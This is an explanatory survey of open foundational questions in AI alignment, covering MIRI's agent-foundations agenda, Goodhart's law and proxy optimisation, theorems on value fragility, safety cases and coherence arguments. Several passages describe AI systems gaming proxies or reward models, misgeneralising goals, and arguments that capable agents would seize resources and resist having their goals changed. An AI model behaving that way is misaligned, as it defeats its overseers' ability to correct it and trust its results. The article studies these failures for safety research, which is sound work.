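# Open foundational problems in AI alignment: are agency, values and optimisation well enough defined?

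## What is the claim that AI alignment rests on confused concepts?

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers, or humanity as a whole, intend. Much of the field works on existing systems by training a model, testing it, finding faults and training it again. Some researchers point out that nobody can yet say exactly what an agent, a goal, a value or an optimiser is, and they expect engineering to stay unreliable until someone can. Agent foundations is the search for mathematical definitions and theorems about agents, with the aim of making AI safe. Most of its early vocabulary came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

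### The textbook picture

The disputed words do have textbook meanings. An agent's *environment* is whatever its observations come from and its actions affect. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment changes. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history of observations. To choose a policy well, the agent needs a *world model*, which is an internal account of how the environment behaves, and a *prior*, which is the set of probabilities it gives its hypotheses before seeing the evidence. It also needs something to aim for, which a *utility function* specifies by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

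*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, uses the example of a pizza delivery drone. A friendly goal will not keep the drone safe if its map marks a highway as the customer's address. To see how belief and goal combine, using invented numbers, suppose the drone's prior gives the map a 90% chance of being right. Landing at the marked spot has utility 10 if the map is right and −100 if it is wrong. Hovering while the customer confirms the address has utility 6 either way. The expected utility of landing is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so the drone hovers. Then its camera picks up a lawn, which it expects to see 80% of the time at a correct address and 5% of the time at a wrong one. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the map is wrong falls from 10% to about 0.7%. The expected utility of landing rises to about 9.2, so the drone lands.

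The result is just as sensitive to the utilities. If the designers had scored a pizza on the highway at −20, landing would have had an expected utility of 7 before any camera evidence, and the drone would have gone ahead despite a one-in-ten chance of landing in traffic.

People often confuse *reward* with utility. A utility function ranks outcomes, whereas a reward is a score the agent receives for what it does, such as one point for each delivery a customer confirms. To defend the model of an agent as an expected-utility maximiser, economists usually appeal to coherence theorems, which derive expected-utility maximisation from axioms about preference.

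### How present systems get their behaviour

Developers train a language model rather than writing down a utility function for it. The model is a neural network, a function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a *loss*, a measure of how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so it is about 1.39 if the model gave that word a 25% chance and about 0.69 if it gave 50%. *Gradient descent* then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, suit human preferences and show a certain character. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's actions with a reward and adjust its policy to earn more.

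Developers may describe at length how they want a model to behave, but the description is a target for training, and the trained model may not match it. In a standard example that Levine recounts, researchers trained a video game agent to collect a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent went right anyway. It had earned full reward throughout training, but it would have done so whether it had learned to seek the coin or to go right. A person can list the possible goals in a game this simple. No such list exists for a model trained on much of what people have written, and the phrase "the goal it acquired" begins to need a definition.

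### From the 2014 agenda to the rocket analogy

On 23 December 2014, MIRI announced its first research agenda, along with six supporting papers (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The agenda was retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in 2016. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) looked for the parts that nobody had defined in the expected-utility recipe, in which an agent works out what would happen after each available action and takes the best one. The recipe doesn't define which possible worlds to average over when the agent is itself part of the world. It also doesn't define what "would happen" means for a deterministic program that will in fact take exactly one action. If a goal mentions diamonds, which are arrangements of atoms, the recipe doesn't specify what the goal refers to once the agent's physics no longer treats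 atoms as fundamental.

The drone's engineers can settle these matters by hand, with a map, a list of landing sites and a table of utilities, but a system that builds its own picture of the world isn't given any of these. Soares and Fallenstein sorted the gaps into six topics: realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows), Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself), corrigibility (an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers), and value learning.

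They wrote that, despite these gaps, flawed methods of reasoning about "what would happen" might well be good enough to build a smarter-than-human system. They worried that people would then have a powerful system and no account of the problem it was supposed to solve. In their view, a sound understanding includes both what exactly the problem is and why this particular system solves it. They proposed to begin with the first part, since only the second has to wait until the system exists.

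*New paper* (2016) set out MIRI's plan to spend about half its research time on a second agenda, about systems that learn from data, and to keep the other half on agent foundations.

Outsiders still found it hard to see how MIRI's mathematics related to real AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answered them in 2018 with a dialogue called "The Rocket Alignment Problem". An earlier MIRI essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, had divided a Moon mission into three jobs: getting off the ground without an explosion, choosing a landing site, and working out how to reach any chosen site. Only the last corresponds to alignment in MIRI's sense. The dialogue takes place in a world that has aircraft but neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics. Alfonso, a sceptic, proposes to point the craft at the Moon and steer as needed. Beth, who works at a research institute,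 replies that nobody can sketch a path to the Moon even for a simplified rocket. Her colleagues study an ideal cannonball that circles an airless, perfectly round Earth. Alfonso objects that no one will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anybody who could plot a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that her institute cannot solve it.

The dialogue explains well why a safety researcher might study toy problems that no real system will ever meet. As an argument, it relies on hindsight, because every reader knows that Newton's laws were there for Beth to find. That doesn't show that minds have similar laws. Rocket engineers can also learn from a failed launch, so the case for working out the theory first depends on an argument, absent from the dialogue, that a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

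### Deconfusion

The fullest statement of the claim came later in 2018, in MIRI's research update. A group of staff wrote the update, and Nate Soares, then the executive director, signed it. Soares called the work *deconfusion*, by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense" before looking for solutions.

Soares's main example is infinity. At the age of ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor's set theory resolved the confusion in the late nineteenth century by defining two collections as the same size when their members pair off one to one. Adding eight items to the front of the endless list 1, 2, 3 and so on moves every old item down eight places,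 but the new list still pairs off with the original, so its size hasn't changed. Removing one endless collection from another can leave nothing, eight things or endlessly many, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value and his second question has no answer. A student can now learn this in an afternoon without being Cantor's equal, which is the property Soares most wants from work on alignment.

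He then applied the test to himself. He wrote that if pressed to explain what he meant by "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to take care not to talk nonsense, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused. He summed up by saying that "we are currently confused about how to precisely name the alignment problem". He also thought that clearing this up would be serial work, because some confusions can be resolved only after others.

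The admission alone is weak evidence. Biologists do good work while disagreeing about what a species is. Soares gives a similar example in his own history of science. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects using intuitions that he could pass on only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, well before James Clerk Maxwell put them into equations. Soares answers that people have to aim optimisation more precisely as it gets stronger. He adds that evolution produced brains without needing a concept of a goal, and that those brains pursue ice cream and birth control at the expense of the reproductive success that evolution selected for. Gradient descent could likewise produce a capable system with aims of its own before anyone understood what "aims" meant.

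A second example is more persuasive because readers can try it themselves. Some difficulties of alignment seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, considers only positions on a board, and hardly anyone would fear it even on an implausibly large computer. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. It might mean that the possibilities the system considers include reality as it actually is, but people reasoned well about the world for millennia without suspecting that equations describe it. It might instead mean that the system builds small representations of the whole of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard does not. Soares had no answer and suspected that the questions were badly posed. Most people would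 now agree that an AI agent that browses the web and books flights reasons about the real world, but agreement on easy cases does not establish where the boundary lies.

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default, and he conceded that the case for its progress rested mostly on abstract argument, with few demonstrations. Outsiders therefore had few ways to check whether the concepts were becoming clearer. Other researchers dispute that "confused" describes the state of the field. In 2024, MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication.

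### Ignorance, confusion and foundational questions

Ignorance means lacking the answer to a well-posed question, while confusion means not yet having a well-posed question, perhaps without noticing. Computer chess moved from confusion to ignorance. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations and working backwards from the ends. No computer could finish that search, but people now knew what a chess program was approximating, and they spent the forty-six years between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue on a problem they could state.

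Soares turned this into a rough test in his 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*. The test is whether we could write a program to do a task if we had a computer the size of Jupiter. For any task in which a tamper-proof box scores the answers, we could in principle. The program would try every hypothesis about the box up to some size, keep those that fit its observations, and act to raise the predicted score. But if the task is to fill the universe with diamond, there is no box to provide a score. The program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own world model, and nobody knew how to write that step, even with unlimited computing time. Failing the test shows that an idea is missing, though that idea may not be a neat piece of mathematics.

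A question is foundational for alignment when other alignment questions cannot be stated exactly until someone answers it. For example, "Did training give this model a goal its developers did not intend?" has no exact meaning without a definition of "goal". Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda makes some of these dependencies explicit, such as the need for a theory of logical uncertainty before anyone could formalise how an agent learns about a world that contains the agent. Importance alone does not make a question foundational. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, "absolutely crucial" to reliable software, but left it out mainly because an active community was already working on it. They also did not insist that the work follow a strict order, since they expected early work on Vingean reflection to help show what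 a theory of logical uncertainty would have to do.

Lists of the foundational questions have shifted over twelve years.

| Source | First questions | Further questions |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | What learning problem does an agent inside its environment face? How does one find a goal's terms in a world model? | Decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, corrigibility, value learning |
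| *MIRI's Approach*, 2015 | How would one program a diamond-maker with unlimited computing power? | How to build world models that a program can inspect |
| MIRI, 2018 | What do "optimization" and "aiming" mean? | When does a system reason about the real world? |
| Levine, 2026 | When do programs that can read each other's code cooperate? | What is an agent? What is a learned feature? Which solution does training find? |

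By 2018 MIRI had grouped several of the 2014 questions under the name embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Other researchers in agent foundations also ask which kinds of agents tend to come from evolution or gradient descent, and whether some simple kind of agent would let people correct its goals.

Levine arranges his survey by mathematical field, so coming first doesn't indicate importance. His last two questions concern trained networks and have no real counterpart in the 2014 agenda. The survey also has eight open problems, and in most of them the question is clear but the answer is unknown. One is to find the probability that a small network learns "move right" instead of "go to the coin" in a one-dimensional version of the coin game, where the coin is placed randomly in a small fraction of training episodes. Nobody knows the answer, but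 everybody can agree on what would count as one. Another problem, about networks that learn in sudden stages, is less well defined. The solver must first find the right quantity to measure, and Levine says that the definition is part of the problem. None of the eight requires the solver to define a goal. Where a problem involves one, as in the coin game, Levine supplies it in advance, although he writes elsewhere in the survey that a mathematical account of AI agents would need precise definitions of both goal and belief.

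## Why would safety depend on exact definitions?

Engineers build safe bridges without an exact definition of "bridge", so it isn't obvious that vague ideas about goals and values are dangerous. The best-known argument that they are dangerous appears in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth starts from a plan he calls obvious and stupid, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to bring about the good ones. One problem is that people sometimes label a bad outcome as good, and training then rewards the AI for whatever looks good to them. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn a goal that fits the labels only in situations like those in training, as the game agent did when it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin.

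Wentworth grants that neither fault need do much harm at first, because things that look good to people usually are good. The harm comes from optimisation pressure, a hard search for whatever scores best. He retells a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. Each measure was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the planners wanted. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop matching its target when somebody selects hard for the proxy. A powerful AI would select much harder than a factory manager, so he concludes that rough proxies for human wishes won't be good enough.

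Wentworth's last premise is that some definitions survive this pressure. Suppose engineers try to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio by making the leaked signal have zero correlation with the signals inside. The device can still leak secrets. If an internal signal takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows that the internal signal was 0. Zero *mutual information* is a stricter condition, under which the leak does not change any probability the eavesdropper assigns to the internal signal, so even the cleverest eavesdropper learns nothing about it from the leak. Wentworth calls such a definition a "True Name", a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under strong optimisation. He wants True Names for human values, or for a substitute such as corrigibility. He also wants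 them for "optimiser" and "goal", so that people could inspect a trained system for goals that nobody intended.

A reader objected in the essay's comments that no two physical signals ever have exactly zero mutual information. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within a small amount ε of the true utility everywhere, maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε, because at worst the AI overrates the option it picks by ε and underrates the best option by ε. So the definitions can be approximate, as long as they stay close to the truth everywhere the search can reach. Another commenter pointed out that even a perfect definition of leakage covers only the channels the engineers have thought of, so a proof about radio doesn't help if the device also gives off telltale vibrations.

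The weakest step in the argument is the one from "rough proxies fail" to "we need True Names". Wentworth notes that people got decent nails through competition and reputation long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. He answers that people also botched markets and encryption repeatedly, often with disastrous results, and that the AI failures he has in mind would look fine at first. This is a good reason to want True Names, but it doesn't establish that values have one, or that careful practice couldn't succeed without one.

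### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who said in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, because selecting for high scores also selects for noise that raises them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone and finds that their ability is less exceptional than their height. Manheim and Garrabrant think this happens with any inexact measure, but a coach can allow for it by discounting high scores.

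*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. This can happen because a modeller fitted a simple curve and the terms left out become large at the extremes, or because the world itself behaves differently there. For example, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so someone who learned the pattern perfectly from low towers would still go wrong higher up.

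In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the system in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades does not change how much they have learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model, a network trained to predict people's ratings. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length. A language model trained to score well on it then writes longer answers that are no better.

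*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The nail factory is also an example, because its managers knew what nails were for. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

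### How much value is lost?

How bad the result is depends on more than the mechanism. Suppose an AI must choose among 10,000 options. Each option has a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI has access only to a proxy, the true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution.

The proxy's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.85, so the winning proxy score averages 1.41 × 3.85, or about 5.4. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each supplies half of the winning score, and the AI gets about 2.7 in real value. The winner's proxy score is therefore about twice its real value, but the AI still gets about 70% of the 3.85 it would have averaged by choosing on true value. Searching a million options instead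 of 10,000 raises the average real value to about 3.4.

This is an objection to Wentworth's argument, since the proxy here diverges from its target and strong optimisation is still well worth having. But the objection depends on the error being independent of the value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the general formula for normal distributions. If the value has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, the share of a very high proxy score that is real value approaches (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). The paper proves that value keeps growing with the proxy whenever *a* is greater than *b*. If instead the errors are larger and the AI tends to overrate bad options, with *a* = 1, *b* = 9 and *c* = −2, the share is −1/6, so every extra point of proxy score reduces value by a sixth of a point.

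The shape of the error's distribution matters even more. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme draw shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the value, and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail. It proves, under a mild extra condition on the error, that as the required proxy score rises, the average value of the options that reach it falls back towards the average over all options.

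For example, if the 10,000 values are still normally distributed but the error exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*², the largest error is typically around 100, while the best true value is still only about 4. The winner is almost always the option with the largest error. Because error and value are independent, the winner's true value is close to that of an option picked at random, averaging about 0.03. With a million options the average falls to about 0.003, so searching harder makes the result worse here.

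Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result about chatbot training. Developers commonly penalise a model for its KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs have shifted from those of the original model, to try to keep its outputs in the range where the reward model is accurate. If the reward has heavy tails, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence while providing no more real value than the original model. The researchers then used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of random and machine-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring about those two models.

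Gao and colleagues had found, however, that real quality does fall when a model trains too hard against a small reward model. Light tails and independent errors should have prevented that. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. In one of their counterexamples, only options with values between −1 and 1 have any error, so the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a strong case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where the value is smallest, and the value falls to its lowest possible level as the proxy rises.

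### Two sets of theorems from 2026

Wentworth's 2ε bound covers proxies that are close to the truth everywhere. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that are close almost everywhere. In their model, researchers compare an agent's value function with the human one and deploy the agent if the two are similar enough. The agent then becomes ever better at steering the world towards the states it rates highest. They call its value function *catastrophic* if, whatever optimisation method the agent uses, human value ends up at its lowest possible level as the agent's power grows without limit.

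In a world with *N* possible states, where people find some states better than others but none perfect, a catastrophic function can pass the test exactly when the researchers tolerate disagreement on at least 1/*N* of the states, which is a single state. In the paper's example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People score the best of the four switch settings 0.9 and the one that causes a crash 0. An agent that agrees with people about the other three settings but scores the crash 1.0 disagrees on only a quarter of the settings, and it crashes the trains. Perfect states give some protection, because a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about all of them as well as about a worst state. If people consider 99 of 1,000 states perfect, the agent must be wrong about at least 100.

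When the states form a continuum, no test of this kind is strict enough. The proof adds a spike to the human value function at the worst state, so thin that random sampling will almost never hit it. An agent maximising the altered function chooses that state. Another theorem covers an agent that values everything people value, in the right direction, but trades these things off at different rates. For example, a restaurant agent that wants both more meals and happier customers might serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. If the possible outcomes are bounded, such an agent can push human value down to a given level exactly when human value is that low or lower at some outcome where no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

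These theorems prove that bad proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues note, don't show how likely training is to produce one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and a copy of human values with one very narrow exception at the worst possible state isn't simple. The result about trade-offs is more worrying in practice, because an agent can easily make slightly wrong trade-offs between the things it values without anything odd in its value function.

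In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show that catastrophe is to be expected, not just possible. They study an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, which is probably terrible for everyone. They set a safety threshold between these two outcomes and count anything worse than the threshold as a catastrophe.

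Their main theorem shows that an objective must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about people's true preferences to keep the agent above the threshold. *D* is a KL divergence that grows as the threshold moves further above the result of pursuing a random goal. *p* is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. When *p* is small, the designer has to specify a long list of fallbacks, because most of the safe outcomes they might name will be out of reach.

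For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The formula doesn't require totals that large. If the threshold is 0.5, the random-goal level is 0.01 and *p* is one in a billion, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. For *D* to reach terabytes, the random-goal level would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

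The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p* would still be small, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. Real preferences have far more structure than either version allows. People can also keep correcting an agent as it works, which Marklund and colleagues recommend but the model excludes.

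### Limited optimisation and the fragility of value

If strong optimisation does the damage, developers could use less of it. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any nonzero amount of information, however small, there is an objective containing that much information and a level of optimisation that together do better than the harmless, ignorant robot. They assume that some of the best ignorant policies in fact turn out better than others. The result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a right amount of optimisation exists, but developers still have to find it.

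Cross and colleagues favour *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1% of options instead of taking the best one. In the example with normal errors, this reduces the real value from 2.7 to about 1.9, but with heavy-tailed errors it raises the value from 0.03 to about 0.2. The developer may not know which kind of error they have. Developers also need a way to measure how hard a system is optimising, and how to do that is disputed. They also have to accept a weaker product than a less cautious competitor might sell. The results on KL divergence show that the wrong kind of limit may have little effect.

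The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that value is so fragile. In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, he pointed out that the argument, if it works, also applies to people. Two decent people who care about the same things in slightly different proportions should each expect a disaster if the other could optimise the world without limit. Many readers will find that implausible and conclude that the argument proves too much. The theorem about trade-offs gives a more precise answer, since these two people satisfy its assumptions. Whether one could ruin the world for the other depends on whether the frontier of possible worlds includes some that the other would find terrible. Everyday experience is weak evidence either way, because although people mostly get along despite their differences, none of them has ever had unlimited power to optimise.

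### The argument from safety cases

Austin Long, a doctoral student among safety engineers at the University of York, gives a reason for wanting definitions that does not rely on Goodhart's law. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

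Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that before engineers can begin a safety case, they must draw a *system boundary* around the parts of the world the designer is responsible for. If the boundary is too tight, nobody is responsible for some risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things beyond their control. Engineers must also specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they will vouch for the system, and decide what counts as harm. For a delivery drone, the boundary might enclose the aircraft and its software, the domain might be daylight and moderate wind, and harm might mean injury or damage to property. Long argues that anyone who tries this with an advanced AI immediately runs into the scientific problems that agent foundations studies.

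An AI agent may write programs, delegate work to other agents and leave notes for later copies of itself, and it is unclear which of these count as part of the system. Unlike a drone, which can't change the weather, a capable agent can change the conditions it works in, and so leave the domain in which engineers tested it. Harm is also harder to define, because a user may never complain if an assistant slowly changes what they want.

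Long's argument supports a more modest conclusion than Wentworth's. Aviation engineers settled their boundaries and definitions of harm largely by convention, and revised them after accidents, without any theorem about what an aircraft is. An AI company could do the same, and a convention that inspectors can check may be more useful than a theorem that nobody can apply. But engineers' safety cases normally leave out contrived situations that the system was not designed for, which is reasonable for a drone because it doesn't search for them. An AI that searches hard for high scores might find the situations that its safety case left out.

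## Must a capable system act as if it maximised a utility function?

Cross, Marklund and their colleagues proved their theorems about agents that maximise a fixed objective. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume such an agent, and add that it would gather resources and resist attempts to change its goals. The usual defence of the assumption is that a system which doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility will waste things it cares about, and that a sufficiently capable system won't waste them.

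### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to outcomes with known probabilities. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. X ⪰ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ⪰ Y but not Y ⪰ X, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, it is indifferent, written X ∼ Y. The theorem has four axioms:

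- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all X and Y, X ⪰ Y or Y ⪰ X.
- *Transitivity*: preferences carry over from one comparison to the next. If X ⪰ Y and Y ⪰ Z, then X ⪰ Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z.
- *Continuity*: nothing is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles the matter. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

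An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ⪰ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with temperature.

To see how the proof works, suppose an assistant that books flights ranks an on-time arrival best, an hour's delay second and a cancellation worst. Give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst 0. *Preferences and Utility*, a chapter of an AI textbook, states the continuity axiom as the condition that, at some probability, the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble on the other two. If the assistant is indifferent between a certain delay and a 90% chance of arriving on time (with a 10% chance of cancellation), the delay has utility 0.9. The independence axiom then lets us replace the delay with that gamble wherever it occurs. A ticket with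 even odds of being on time or an hour late is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the assistant prefers a ticket with a 96% chance of being on time and a 4% chance of cancellation. The utility function summarises the assistant's preferences, and the theorem does not require the assistant to calculate utilities.

### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't show why an agent should satisfy the axioms. For transitivity, the usual argument is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers a ticket to Lisbon over one to Madrid, Madrid over Naples, and Naples over Lisbon, and will pay $10 to swap any ticket for one it prefers. If it starts with the Lisbon ticket, it will pay a dealer $10 to swap Lisbon for Naples, $10 to swap Naples for Madrid, and $10 to swap Madrid for Lisbon. It then has its original ticket and $30 less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

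An agent with cyclic preferences can follow a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. For example, a delivery robot that prefers depot B to A, C to B, and A to C would burn fuel driving around them, even if no one were trying to exploit it.

AI safety writers often say that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the results they cite and found that none proves it. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Leonard Savage's, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments show how a bettor can lose for certain, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete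 class theorem, from statistics, shows that undominated policies maximise expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. They rely on substantive assumptions, however, and those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If an agent can avoid exploitation without having complete preferences, most of the case for the axioms fails.

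### Any behaviour maximises something

A more basic difficulty arises even if every axiom holds. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function gives the agent 1 point whenever it does what its policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 points for anything else. No other policy scores as well. A robot that twitches at random maximises the utility function that ranks its exact sequence of twitches above every other history. Similarly, the ticket-swapping agent is not irrational if it values the round trip at more than $30.

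AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts the point. Saying that a superintelligent AI will maximise a utility function therefore rules out no behaviour. To predict that the AI will seize resources, one has to know what its utility function is about.

In reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but proposes to count a system as a maximiser only if describing it that way gives the shorter program for its behaviour. In chess, "search for checkmate" is far shorter than a table of the right move in every position. The twitching robot's utility function contains its entire policy, so describing the robot as a maximiser makes the program no shorter. This condition seems right as far as it goes, but it makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, and we still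 need a way to measure it.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) instead restricts what utility can depend on. The agent moves through a deterministic world that it can see completely, and it cares only about the world's state at a fixed final time. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where the agent values every final state equally.

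If a robot can move between any two of a building's three rooms in one step, it might still follow a policy of staying where it is. Suppose that policy is optimal for some ranking of the rooms it could end in. When the robot starts in the kitchen, it could end in the hall but stays put, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall. When it starts in the hall, the reverse must hold. The same applies to every pair of rooms, so all three must be equally good. In general, if an optimal policy sometimes chooses state A over B and sometimes B over A, with both reachable and the same time left, then the final states it reaches from A and from B must be equally good. If such reversals link all the final states, the policy isn't steering towards any of them. The proof doesn't involve trades or an adversary.

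The theorem assumes that there are no rewards along the way. Wentworth and Lorell note that if rewards at earlier steps can be anything, every policy is again optimal for something. They think that coherence rules out behaviour only in "optimization at a distance", when an agent acts now to influence something much later. The theorem thus answers Shah for agents that care about distant outcomes. Whether a given AI will be such an agent is an empirical question about how people build and train it, and Shah himself thought there were good empirical reasons to expect goal-directed systems.

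### Preference gaps

Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always picks something when it has to choose, because lacking a strict preference doesn't always mean being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Call the egg A, the egg with the dollar A+, and the album B. The person prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either of them. This is a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent it as indifference, since B would need the same utility as both A and A+, and A+ must have a higher utility than A.

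Such an agent may be open to money pumps, but Thornley proposes that it avoid them by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose it holds A+ and is offered B, then A in exchange for B. It has no preference against either swap, so without the rule it may accept both and end up a dollar worse off, even if it knew about both offers in advance. The agent with cyclic preferences wanted every trade it made, whereas this agent's preferences merely permit the trades, so it can refuse one without going against them. Under Thornley's rule, once it has given up A+, it won't take A and keeps B instead.

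Even in more complicated cases, the rule won't force the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Taking Z goes against the agent's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is then also worse than X, so an agent that saw this choice coming would have taken X. If the agent lacks the knowledge or the foresight, Thornley says, we can blame its losses on that.

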